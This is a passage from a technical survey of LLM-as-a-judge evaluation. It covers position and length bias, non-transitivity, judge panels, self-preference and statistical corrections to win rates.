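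Across six judges and two datasets, consistency on the furthest-apart pairs correlated strongly with ranking quality (0.90), while consistency on the closest pairs correlated only weakly (0.25). A changed verdict on an obviously unequal pair is therefore a more serious warning about the judge than one on a close pair. But when two checkpoints are similar, most pairs are close, so position bias can affect much of the result even if the judge generally ranks texts well.

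Suppose a judge gives the tuned model a win probability of 0.70 when its response comes first and 0.50 when it comes second. Always showing it first gives a win rate of 70%. Judging both orders and averaging gives 60%. Choosing the order at random for each prompt also gives about 60% over many prompts. Random ordering needs half as many judgments as judging both orders, but the result varies more because the tuned model may happen to come first more often than second.

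*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) indirectly supports random ordering. It varied the order of the possible scores in the judge's rubric, rather than the order of two responses, and collected ten judgments per item. In 10 of 12 settings, the judge's scores agreed with human scores about as well under random orders as under exactly balanced ones. Balanced orders did better than a fixed order in 8 of the 12, mainly with the most biased judges.

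Soumik found that swapping the order of the responses can make a judge less accurate. The method recorded a tie when the two orders gave different winners. On 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one response is clearly better and the other has misleading surface appeal, agreement with the correct labels fell from 83.5% to 76.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 73.4% to 62.3% for GPT-4o and from 66.5% to 60.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. On MT-Bench, where human labels include ties, swapping raised agreement by 0.7 to 4.7 points across the five judges.

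The scoring rule explains the losses on LLMBar. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 70 of 100 pairs, wrong in both on 10, and changes its verdict on 20 when the order is swapped. In a single order, it is right on 80 pairs on average. If each changed verdict becomes a tie, its accuracy falls to 70% when ties count as errors but stays at 80% when they count as half right. A win rate that counts a changed verdict as half a win avoids the problem, because it equals the average of the win rates in the two orders.

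A better prompt can also reduce the number of changed verdicts. With a minimal prompt, swapping turned 32.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's MT-Bench verdicts into ties. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, ties fell to 12.5% and agreement with humans rose from 58.8% to 69.5%.

### Changing the opponent

Ranking two models by their win rates against the same opponent works well only if the judge's preferences are consistent across opponents. Suppose model A beats B with probability 0.6, and B beats C with probability 0.6, so the odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case. Under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply, so A should beat C with odds of 2.25 to 1, a probability of 0.69. If A instead beats C with probability 0.55, the order is still A, B, C, but the three probabilities don't fit a single scale of quality. If A beats C with probability 0.45, the judge prefers A to B, B to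 C, and C to A, so its preferences are non-transitive.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) chose groups of three models with large or small differences in ability, and counted the AlpacaEval prompts on which the judge's three verdicts were non-transitive. They averaged each verdict over both orders of the two responses.

| Differences between the models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
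|---|---|---|
| A well ahead of B, B well ahead of C | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| A well ahead of B, B close to C | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| A close to B, B well ahead of C | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| A close to B, B close to C | 8.5% | 20.9% |

When a judge compares three models in pairs, two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A judge that chose at random would therefore produce a cycle 25% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to that rate however much the models differed. For over 96% of prompts, the order of the responses changed at least one of its three verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo did much better, but its verdicts were most often non-transitive when all three models were closely matched.

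Judging each pair in both orders, instead of in one order chosen at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive cases by 17% to 44%. Part of this reduction may come from averaging, since Xu and colleagues called the judge four times per comparison when they swapped the order. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose averaged verdicts were often close to 0.5, judging both orders slightly increased non-transitive cases. Letting the judge declare ties worsened both position bias and non-transitivity. Asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased non-transitivity.

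When Xu and colleagues averaged over all prompts, they found no cycles among 20 models, but smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o had a win rate of 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Bradley–Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also have a win rate of 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but the actual rate was 72%. A gap of this size doesn't prove that the judge is inconsistent, because averaging over different prompts can produce it even when the judge's verdicts on each prompt follow Bradley–Terry.

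These inconsistencies still affect rankings. Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the opponent. Only 20% of the models had the same rank every time.

In a round-robin tournament, the judge compares every pair of models, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the results into one score per model. Xu and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with Chatbot Arena's human ranking. With an adjustment for response length, the rank correlation was 96.4% for the tournament and 95.0% for AlpacaEval, which compares every model with the same opponent. Without the adjustment, the correlations were 85.4% and 81.4%. Adjusting for length therefore helped much more than adding opponents did. With only 20 models, a gain of 1.4 points can come from a few small changes in rank.

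A full round robin, in which every model is compared with every other, takes 3 pairings for three models and 190 for twenty. Xu and colleagues propose adding new models through a tournament similar to the Swiss system in chess, where players meet opponents with similar results. After each round, the method re-estimates the new model's strength and picks an opponent near that level. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 then takes about 5 pairings instead of 19, and the final rankings match human votes almost as well as those from a full round robin.

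**Choosing a single opponent.** *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as the single opponent on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version. It measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, τ with the human ranking ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on the opponent, with an average of 0.48. Comparing every pair of models directly gave 0.50, so a good single opponent can do as well.

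The worst opponent was o3, the strongest model in the set. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts didn't show which of the others was better. The weakest models were poor opponents for the opposite reason, and models in the middle of the ranking worked best. The choice of opponent mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. Replacing the worst of five judges with the best raised τ by 0.18 in a full round robin, while replacing the worst opponent with the best raised it by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge.

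Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing models directly when there is a natural baseline or at most three models. Both cases are common in preference tuning. The reference model is the natural baseline for testing whether tuning helped, and a developer choosing between two checkpoints can have the judge compare their responses with each other. Direct comparison doesn't rely on transitivity, and it doesn't waste prompts on an opponent that beats both checkpoints.

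### Using several judges

A single judge can pass all these checks and still have unusual preferences. Yagubyan's two judges had similar flip rates, but their majority verdicts agreed on only 22 of 29 tasks, or 76%. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two judges would have agreed by chance on about 51% of tasks, given how often each chose each verdict. Kappa is therefore (0.76 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.51, which is usually called moderate agreement. In three of the seven disagreements, one judge declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Both judges came from OpenAI, so the test doesn't show how far judges from different companies would differ.

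Ayyagari's four judges, from Google and Anthropic, ranked the ten models similarly on AlpacaEval (τ between 0.87 and 0.96) but less so on Arena-Hard (0.42 to 0.87). At 0.42, two judges disagree about the order of roughly 13 of the 45 model pairs. A length limit had cut off some of the Arena-Hard answers, and some judges may have penalised this more than others. Ayyagari also listed 15 pairs of models in which one should be better, for example because it is the larger model from the same company. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 12 of these pairs in the expected order in all ten runs, but only 8 pairs came out as expected with every judge.

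A common response is to let a panel of judges vote. This helps less than the number of judges suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel carries about as much information as this number of independent judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies as judges. On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, ρ was 0.44, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two independent judges. Its majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. But identifying the best judge requires correct labels, so a developer without them can still use a panel to avoid relying on a single bad judge.

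In Kohli's other tests, models classified how two sentences relate, and the results were similar. On one of these datasets, five judges provided 90% of the independent information that nine did. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds a somewhat weaker correlation of 0.21 among ten open-weight judges, so the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Treating their votes as independent understates the variance of the average vote by a factor of 2.85, so a difference between two models can look statistically significant when it isn't. Using judges from different model families, or with different prompts or training seeds, did not remove the shared errors.

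Repeating and swapping comparisons can help find the panel verdicts most likely to be wrong. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) gives each verdict a risk score without using correct labels. The score rises when the panel's overall preference is weak, when individual judges are unsure or differ from the verdict predicted from the rest of the panel, and when verdicts change after a swap or a change of rubric. The majority vote of 17 judges disagreed with the human label on 34% of pairs from Chatbot Arena, but on 20% of the half with the lowest risk scores.

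In one reported example, all the judges chose the same answer, but their preferences were unusually sensitive to the order of the answers, and the human label favoured the other answer. A developer with a limited budget for human labels could have people label such cases first. Those cases would not be a random sample, though, so the judges' error rate on them would not apply to the whole prompt set.

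## Measuring the judge's preference for length, style and familiar text

Repeating a comparison averages out a judge's random variation, and judging both orders cancels its position bias. Neither corrects a preference for a feature of the response itself, such as its length, because that feature is present in every repeat and in both orders. Adding prompts doesn't correct the preference either, and only makes the estimate of a misleading win rate more precise.

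A judge's preference for length is a particular problem when evaluating preference-tuned models. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) points out that human and model raters both tend to prefer the longer of two responses, and that models trained on such preferences tend to write longer ones. A model's win rate can therefore rise because its answers are better, longer or both.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

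Dubois and colleagues designed length-controlled AlpacaEval to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the opponent's. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference between model m and baseline b on instruction x:

P(m beats b on x) = σ( (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ )

- **Model term.** θₘ − θ_b is the overall gap between the two models.
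- **Length term.** Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so an enormous difference counts little more than a large one. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict, and each model has its own.
- **Instruction term.** γₓ measures how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and ψₘ − ψ_b measures how much the model's results depend on that difficulty.

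To remove the effect of length, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, compute the win probability for every instruction and average the results. Suppose the model term is −0.4, the instruction term is 0 and φ is 1. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is tanh(1) = 0.76 and the predicted win probability is σ(0.36) = 0.59. Without the length term, the probability is σ(−0.4) = 0.40.

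The instruction difficulties come from a joint regression over all the models on the leaderboard. The other coefficients come from a separate fit for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the existing scores.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible:

| Model | Win rate, concise | Win rate, detailed | Length-controlled, concise | Length-controlled, detailed |
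|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo is also the opponent, so with its normal prompt it scores 50% by definition. The gap between its win rates when asked for more detail and when asked for less was 41 percentage points before length control and 10 points afterwards. Dubois and colleagues report that the normalized variation across prompts fell from 25% to 10%. In percentage points, however, the gap shrank only slightly for Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4, and it grew for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Part of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a model that has to be brief can leave out something useful.

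Length control also brought the leaderboard closer to human votes. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena increased from 0.94 to 0.98 in 2024, although a bootstrap test of the improvement gave a p-value of 0.07. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places, while a preference-tuned Mistral model with answers more than twice as long fell 8.

Correcting for length can change which tuned model scores higher. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* compared ordinary DPO on Llama 3 8B with a version that also trained on prompts containing word limits. The second model had a lower raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (7.2% against 7.8%) but a higher length-controlled win rate (15.7% against 13.9%). Its answers averaged 158 words, compared with 188 for the ordinary DPO model.

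### Objections to length control

A developer can still raise a length-controlled win rate by choosing the right response length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* varied the word limits in prompts to a Llama 3 8B model trained to obey them. The same model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%.

The same paper argues that many requests have no correct length. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for two sentences or several pages, depending on where the answer will appear. The paper proposes stating a word limit in each prompt and counting any answer over the limit as a loss. Under this rule, Llama 3 70B had a win rate of 38.5% and GPT-4 Turbo had one of 29.2%. On the ordinary prompts, their length-controlled win rates were 34.4% and 55.0%. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49% of prompts and Llama on 10%. The new score therefore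 depends on both answer quality and keeping to the word limit, which suits a developer who needs both.

Length control also relies on the two models' answers overlapping in length. The regression estimates the effect of length from variation in the length difference across prompts, then predicts the result for a difference of zero. That prediction stays within the data if the tuned model's answers are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the opponent's, but if they are always twice as long, it is an extrapolation that depends on the assumed shape of the length term.

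Dubois and colleagues showed how wrong such an extrapolation can be. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length and predicted 25.9% at equal length. Penalising large values of φ reduced the prediction to 12.2%, more than three times the raw figure.

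A simpler correction, the length-balanced win rate, averages the model's win rate on prompts where its answer is longer and its win rate on prompts where its answer is shorter. This requires enough prompts of both kinds. The same trick raised the length-balanced win rate by 40.8 points.

Length control offers little protection against deliberate cheating either: a constant output, unrelated to the instructions, once reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

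### Differences between judges

AlpacaEval's correction estimates how length affects one judge, GPT-4 Turbo, but length affects other judges differently. Soumik tested five judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. The length score below is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The style score makes the same comparison between two answers with identical content, one in markdown (headings, lists and bold type) and the other in plain prose.

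| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, a score of −0.12 means the shorter answer won six more times than the longer one, so Claude's apparent preference for brevity could be due to chance. The preferences of Llama and Gemini Pro are much clearer. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding, which may have made the two Gemini judges more favorable to the longer answers.

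These judges could still recognize when a longer answer was better. In each of 25 other pairs, Soumik set a complete answer against the same answer cut to about 40% of its length, and the judges chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time.

The preference for markdown is larger than the preference for length in four of the five judges, and AlpacaEval's length term does not remove it. To check whether readers find markdown clearer, Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and between 73% and 97% for the other four judges. Asking the judge to reason step by step lowered the style score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. Converting both answers to plain text before judging removes the difference in formatting, but the comparison then ignores formatting that users might want.

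Word count is only a rough measure of what judges reward. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equal content, one of which had extra clauses that sounded authoritative but added no facts. The judge chose the longer answer every time. When the extra text was obvious filler, it preferred the shorter answer. A correction based on word count would treat both kinds of extra text alike.

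### Why comparisons cannot separate quality from elaboration

A natural way to remove such a bias is to add the feature to a Bradley–Terry model, estimate its effect and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove that this cannot work from comparisons alone if every response has its own quality score and a fixed value of the feature. Their model is

P(a beats b) = σ( θₐ − θ_b + c · (xₐ − x_b) + κ )

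where θ is the quality of a response, x is 1 if the response is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, c is the judge's preference for elaboration, and κ is its preference for whichever response comes first. Now choose any number δ, add δx to the quality of every response, and subtract δ from c:

(θₐ + δxₐ) − (θ_b + δx_b) + (c − δ)(xₐ − x_b) + κ = θₐ − θ_b + c · (xₐ − x_b) + κ

The terms in δ cancel, so every predicted probability stays the same. Suppose an elaborate answer beats a terse one 73% of the time once position bias is removed, a gap of 1 inside the sigmoid. The two answers could be equally good with c = 1, the elaborate answer could be better by 1 with c = 0, or it could be worse by 1 with c = 2. More comparisons give a better estimate of the 73%, but they don't show which explanation is correct.

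Comparisons determine each response's apparent quality, q = θ + cx, up to a constant. They also determine κ, because the evaluator can show the same two responses in both orders. But the evaluator cannot change a response's elaboration without changing its text.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues confirmed the result on 48 sets of real verdicts. They varied c, re-estimated the quality scores each time, and measured how well the model fitted the data. The fit was identical for every value of c, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

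Software will still return an estimate of c, because analysts usually add a prior, an assumption that pulls the quality scores and c towards zero. With N responses, a pull of strength λ on the quality scores and of strength 1/τ² on c, the estimate is

ĉ = λN · Cov(q, x) / (λN · Var(x) + 1/τ²)

Apart from some shrinkage, this formula treats every part of apparent quality that varies with elaboration as bias, which is right only if true quality is unrelated to elaboration. On SummEval, the dataset of news summaries, people also gave longer summaries higher scores. After correcting for length, the method identified 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%. In simulations, the correction did harm once the correlation between quality and elaboration passed a threshold of 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the set-up.

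**Writing the same content in two styles.** The proof fails if two responses have the same quality score but differ in elaboration. Xu, Zeng and colleagues wrote a terse and an elaborate version of each answer, with the same factual statements in both. When the judge compares the two versions, their quality scores cancel, and the verdict depends only on c and κ. The data can therefore be used to distinguish between values of c. Across the values tested, the log-likelihood varied by 10.8 with 8 answers and by 172.7 with 40. In the original design, it did not vary at any sample size.

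This remedy assumes that the two versions are equally good, which is easier to ensure for a list of facts than for an essay or a piece of advice. A developer also can't apply it to a tuned model's answers without rewriting them. The developer can use constructed pairs to measure the bias of several judges and choose one with little bias, if the measured bias carries over to the evaluation prompts. Otherwise, human labels can show whether a correction helps on the task.

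**Results on fifteen judges.** To test judges against a known answer, Xu, Zeng and colleagues built sets of 30 short texts about the Moon. Each text contained six statements drawn from a list of true and false statements, and exactly five texts in each set had no false statements. The researchers added empty elaboration to texts at random, so it was almost unrelated to quality. The table shows the share of the five correct texts that ranked in the top five, with and without a correction for elaboration.

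| Judge | Estimated c | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.78 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 1.45 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.32 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Phi-4 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | −0.98 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.05 to 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

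The correction greatly helped five cheap judges, but assigning elaboration at random guaranteed that its main assumption was true. Only the gains for Llama and Qwen, which judged ten sets each, were individually statistically significant. The stronger judges ranked the texts perfectly without the correction. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 judged only one set each, and telling true statements about the Moon from false ones is easier than comparing two good answers to an open question.

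**What the proof means for AlpacaEval.** AlpacaEval's regression has one quality score per model, whereas the proof assumes one per response. A model answers 805 instructions, and how much longer its answers are than the baseline's varies by instruction. The regression can therefore estimate φ from whether the model wins more often where its answer is relatively longer. In the extreme case of the overlap problem, the difference in length would be the same on every instruction, so the length term would be a constant and no data could separate it from the model term.

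The regression avoids the impossibility by assuming instead that, after accounting for the difficulty of the instruction, a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones. This can be false. A model may write longer and better answers on subjects it knows well, and the regression would then count some of that quality as length bias. Giving every answer its own quality score would remove the assumption but bring back the problem in the proof. The higher correlation with Chatbot Arena suggests that the assumption worked well enough to rank a varied group of models in 2024. It doesn't show that the assumption holds for two checkpoints of one model, where tuning may have added both useful detail and padding.

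### Preference for the judge's own text

Judges also tend to favour their own answers, a bias called self-preference. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) measured it in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using Chatbot Arena conversations with human votes. GPT-4 as judge agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred another model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among eight judges, three of which slightly undervalued their own answers.

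The figure for GPT-4 probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. The other 12% are likely to include many close calls and careless votes, on which even an unbiased judge would often side with GPT-4. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a judge that can't solve a hard question may also accept its own wrong answer simply because it can't detect the mistake. The paper proposes checking how often the judge accepts equally wrong answers from another model of similar ability, and counting only the excess as self-preference.

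Judges favour their own answers even when a computer program can check the right verdict. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked twelve judges whether pieces of code would pass particular tests. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failing code by the rate at which it wrongly passed failing code from unrelated models. The ratio was clearly above 1 for eight of the twelve. It was highest for GPT-5, at 20, although 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were right. On a test of instruction-following, self-preference was considerably stronger when judges compared two answers, as they do to produce win rates, than when they checked one answer against a list of criteria.

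Hiding which model wrote each answer does not stop judges from favoring their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and revealing the models' identities reduced this effect by about 8%. In a different setting, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that judges' scores for identical text changed with the author named on it, so it is still sensible to leave names out.

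The bias extends to related models, which matters for preference tuning because a tuned Llama model may well be evaluated by a Llama judge. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (*Who Judges Matters*, 2026) had judges from four open model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers from all four families to 194 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. No judge saw its own answers.

A judge's support for its own family's answers depends on their quality as well as any bias, so the bias is measured by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% support, while the other judges gave them 54.4%, also above the 50% average. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 49.7%, compared with 42.1% from the other judges. Qwen and Yi therefore each gained about 7.6 points from their own family's judge. Across the four families, the average gain was 6.7 points. Accounting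 for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs did not reduce the effect.

A bias of this size doesn't always change a ranking. Dubois and colleagues ranked five models with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges, and all three produced the same order. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, compared with 32.7% and 28.2% from the other two judges. Part of that difference reflects general leniency, since Mistral Large also gave higher win rates to the other models that trailed GPT-4 Turbo. Those five models were mostly far apart in quality, but Awuni and colleagues point out that 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in AlpacaEval's top ten.

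### Preference for probable text

A judge might favour its own family's answers because their wording is familiar to it. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity, which is e raised to the negative of the average log-probability per token. A lower perplexity means that the model assigns the text a higher probability per token. The response "Ten minutes" from the earlier example had an average log-probability of −0.92, so its perplexity is 2.5.

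Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of responses by the difference in their perplexity to the judge, and compared the judge's choices with human choices in each group. Four of the six open models they tested favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did, and newer Llama models did the same. Most judges showed a similar pattern whether or not they had written one of the responses. This suggests that self-preference is at least partly a preference for probable text, and that a judge typically assigns high probability to its own text. They could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, because its provider did not provide the necessary probabilities.

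Awuni and colleagues found the same pattern between model families. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for others, or typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%. When they added this difference to their statistical model, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. They do not conclude that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. Some other property could make an answer both more predictable and better, and adding a variable to this kind of model can change the other coefficients even if that variable isn't a cause. They measured only the first 400 characters of each answer.

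Other results suggest that perplexity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied judges choosing between answers in English and in other languages. For one multilingual judge, the correlation between its preference and the difference in log-perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in its preference. The judge still tended to favour English when the difference in perplexity was the same.

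*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* concludes that familiarity was not a substantial cause of self-preference in its experiments. The judges scored selections they had made rather than text they had written, and their apparent self-preference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. This design deliberately removed differences in writing style, so it may also have removed much of what makes a judge's own prose familiar to it.

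If judges do reward probable text, likelihood and win rate could rise together without any improvement in quality. The likelihood in a training log is the probability the tuned model assigns to the chosen responses, whereas the probability that could affect a verdict is the one the judge assigns to the tuned model's new responses. The two can be linked if a model related to the judge wrote or selected the chosen responses. Tuning that raises the likelihood of those responses would tend to make the tuned model write in a similar way, so the judge would assign its new responses a higher probability and favour them.

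The same mechanism could lower a win rate. If tuning moves the model towards unusual wording, the judge may penalise answers that are just as good as before. Decoding settings could also affect the win rate, because a low temperature favours tokens that have high probability under the tuned model, and many of them will probably have high probability under a related judge too.

Familiarity had a modest effect in the data from Awuni and colleagues. An advantage of one standard deviation in the judge's log-probability would raise a response's chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. That would not explain a jump from 50% to 70%, but it could matter when two checkpoints are a few points apart. These studies tested language models prompted for a verdict, so they don't show whether a reward model, such as the judge used by Shi and colleagues, has the same preference.

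A developer whose judge has downloadable weights can record the judge's log-probability for every response with one extra pass per response. If the win rate and these log-probabilities rise together during training, a second judge from an unrelated family can show whether the gain depends on the first judge. Using a regression to subtract the effect of familiarity is less safe, because familiarity, like elaboration, is a fixed feature of each response, and clear, correct writing may also be easier to predict. Awuni and colleagues suggest a more direct experiment, which they have not run, that would change how predictable the text is while keeping its quality the same and test whether the verdicts change.

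## Correcting the win rate with human labels and stating its uncertainty

A win rate comes from a limited set of prompts, and another set of the same size would give a somewhat different figure. For N yes/no verdicts with an average of W, the usual 95% margin of sampling error is

1.96 · √( W(1 − W) / N )

At a win rate near 50%, the margin is ±4.7 percentage points with the 433 prompts that Shi and colleagues used, and ±3.5 points with AlpacaEval's 805. Halving the margin requires four times as many prompts, so a margin of ±1 point would require about 9,600. The formula already includes the judge's random variation between repeats, because that variation contributes to the spread of the verdicts.

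When the judge outputs probabilities, the margin is 1.96 times their standard deviation divided by √N. This is usually smaller than the margin for binary verdicts, because probabilities vary less than zeros and ones. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin for 433 prompts is ±2.8 points.

### Comparing checkpoints prompt by prompt

Two checkpoints that answer the same prompts tend to win and lose on the same ones, because some prompts suit the opponent and others don't. Their sampling errors therefore partly cancel in the difference between their win rates. To use this, a developer subtracts one checkpoint's verdict from the other's on each prompt, then computes the mean and standard deviation of the differences.

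Suppose checkpoint A wins on 234 of 433 prompts and checkpoint B on 217, a lead of 3.9 points. Treating the two win rates as independent gives a margin of ±6.6 points, so the lead could easily be chance. But suppose the checkpoints have the same result on 390 prompts, while A alone wins on 30 and B alone on 13. Comparing them prompt by prompt then gives a margin of ±2.9 points, so the lead is unlikely to be chance. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends intervals on such differences for the same reason.

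The bootstrap is another way to get an interval. It recomputes a result on many random resamples of the data. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, advises resampling whole prompts, so that the verdicts on both models stay together. Arawjo found in simulations that bootstrap intervals are often unreliable with fewer than 100 items, so they suit a prompt set of several hundred better than a small set of human labels.

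Neither method corrects for the bias from choosing the best of many checkpoints. The highest of 39 win rates is probably high partly by luck, so the developer should measure the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the Rogan–Gladen correction

More prompts reduce sampling error, but they don't reduce the judge's systematic errors. Measuring those errors requires pairs of responses that both people and the judge have compared. Two numbers describe how a yes/no judge errs, if the human verdict counts as correct:

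- **Sensitivity (q₁)** is the share of the tuned model's true wins that the judge also calls wins.
- **Specificity (q₀)** is the share of its true losses that the judge also calls losses.

Let θ be the win rate that people would give and p the win rate that the judge gives on average. The judge reports a win either when it recognises a true win or when it mistakes a loss for one:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

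Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model judges.

For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the formula becomes θ = (p − 0.3) / 0.6. A model with a reported win rate of 60% then has a true win rate of 50%, so it looks clearly better than its opponent although people see no difference overall. A model with a reported 66% has a true 60%, so a true gap of 10 points between the two models looks like 6. The two kinds of error cancel at a true win rate of 75%, and this judge overstates win rates below that and understates those above it.

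Such unequal error rates can result from the biases described earlier. If the tuned model writes longer answers than its opponent and the judge favours length, the judge will miss few of the model's true wins but report many false ones. The correction works even if the cause is unknown, but it can't remove a preference that the human raters share, because their verdicts define the true win rate.

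If the judge is equally accurate on wins and losses, with q₀ = q₁ = q, the relation simplifies to

p − 0.5 = (2q − 1)(θ − 0.5)

Symmetric errors therefore pull every win rate towards 50%. With q = 0.8, a true 70% appears as 62% and a true 30% as 38%. Models keep their order if the judge has the same error rates on all of them, but real differences become harder to distinguish from sampling error. The shrinkage also weakens correlations between the win rate and other statistics, such as likelihood.

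When verdicts can be wins, ties or losses, a three-by-three table of human and judge verdicts replaces the two error rates. The table has more numbers to estimate, so it requires more human labels, especially if ties are rare.

### The interval around a corrected win rate

A corrected win rate is less certain than the raw one, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. With n judge verdicts, m₁ labelled true wins and m₀ labelled true losses, Lee and colleagues give the variance as

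[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

The first term is the sampling error in the judge's win rate, and the other two are the errors in specificity and sensitivity. The denominator magnifies all three, and it shrinks as the judge gets closer to guessing. In the example it is 0.36, so dividing by it nearly triples the variance.

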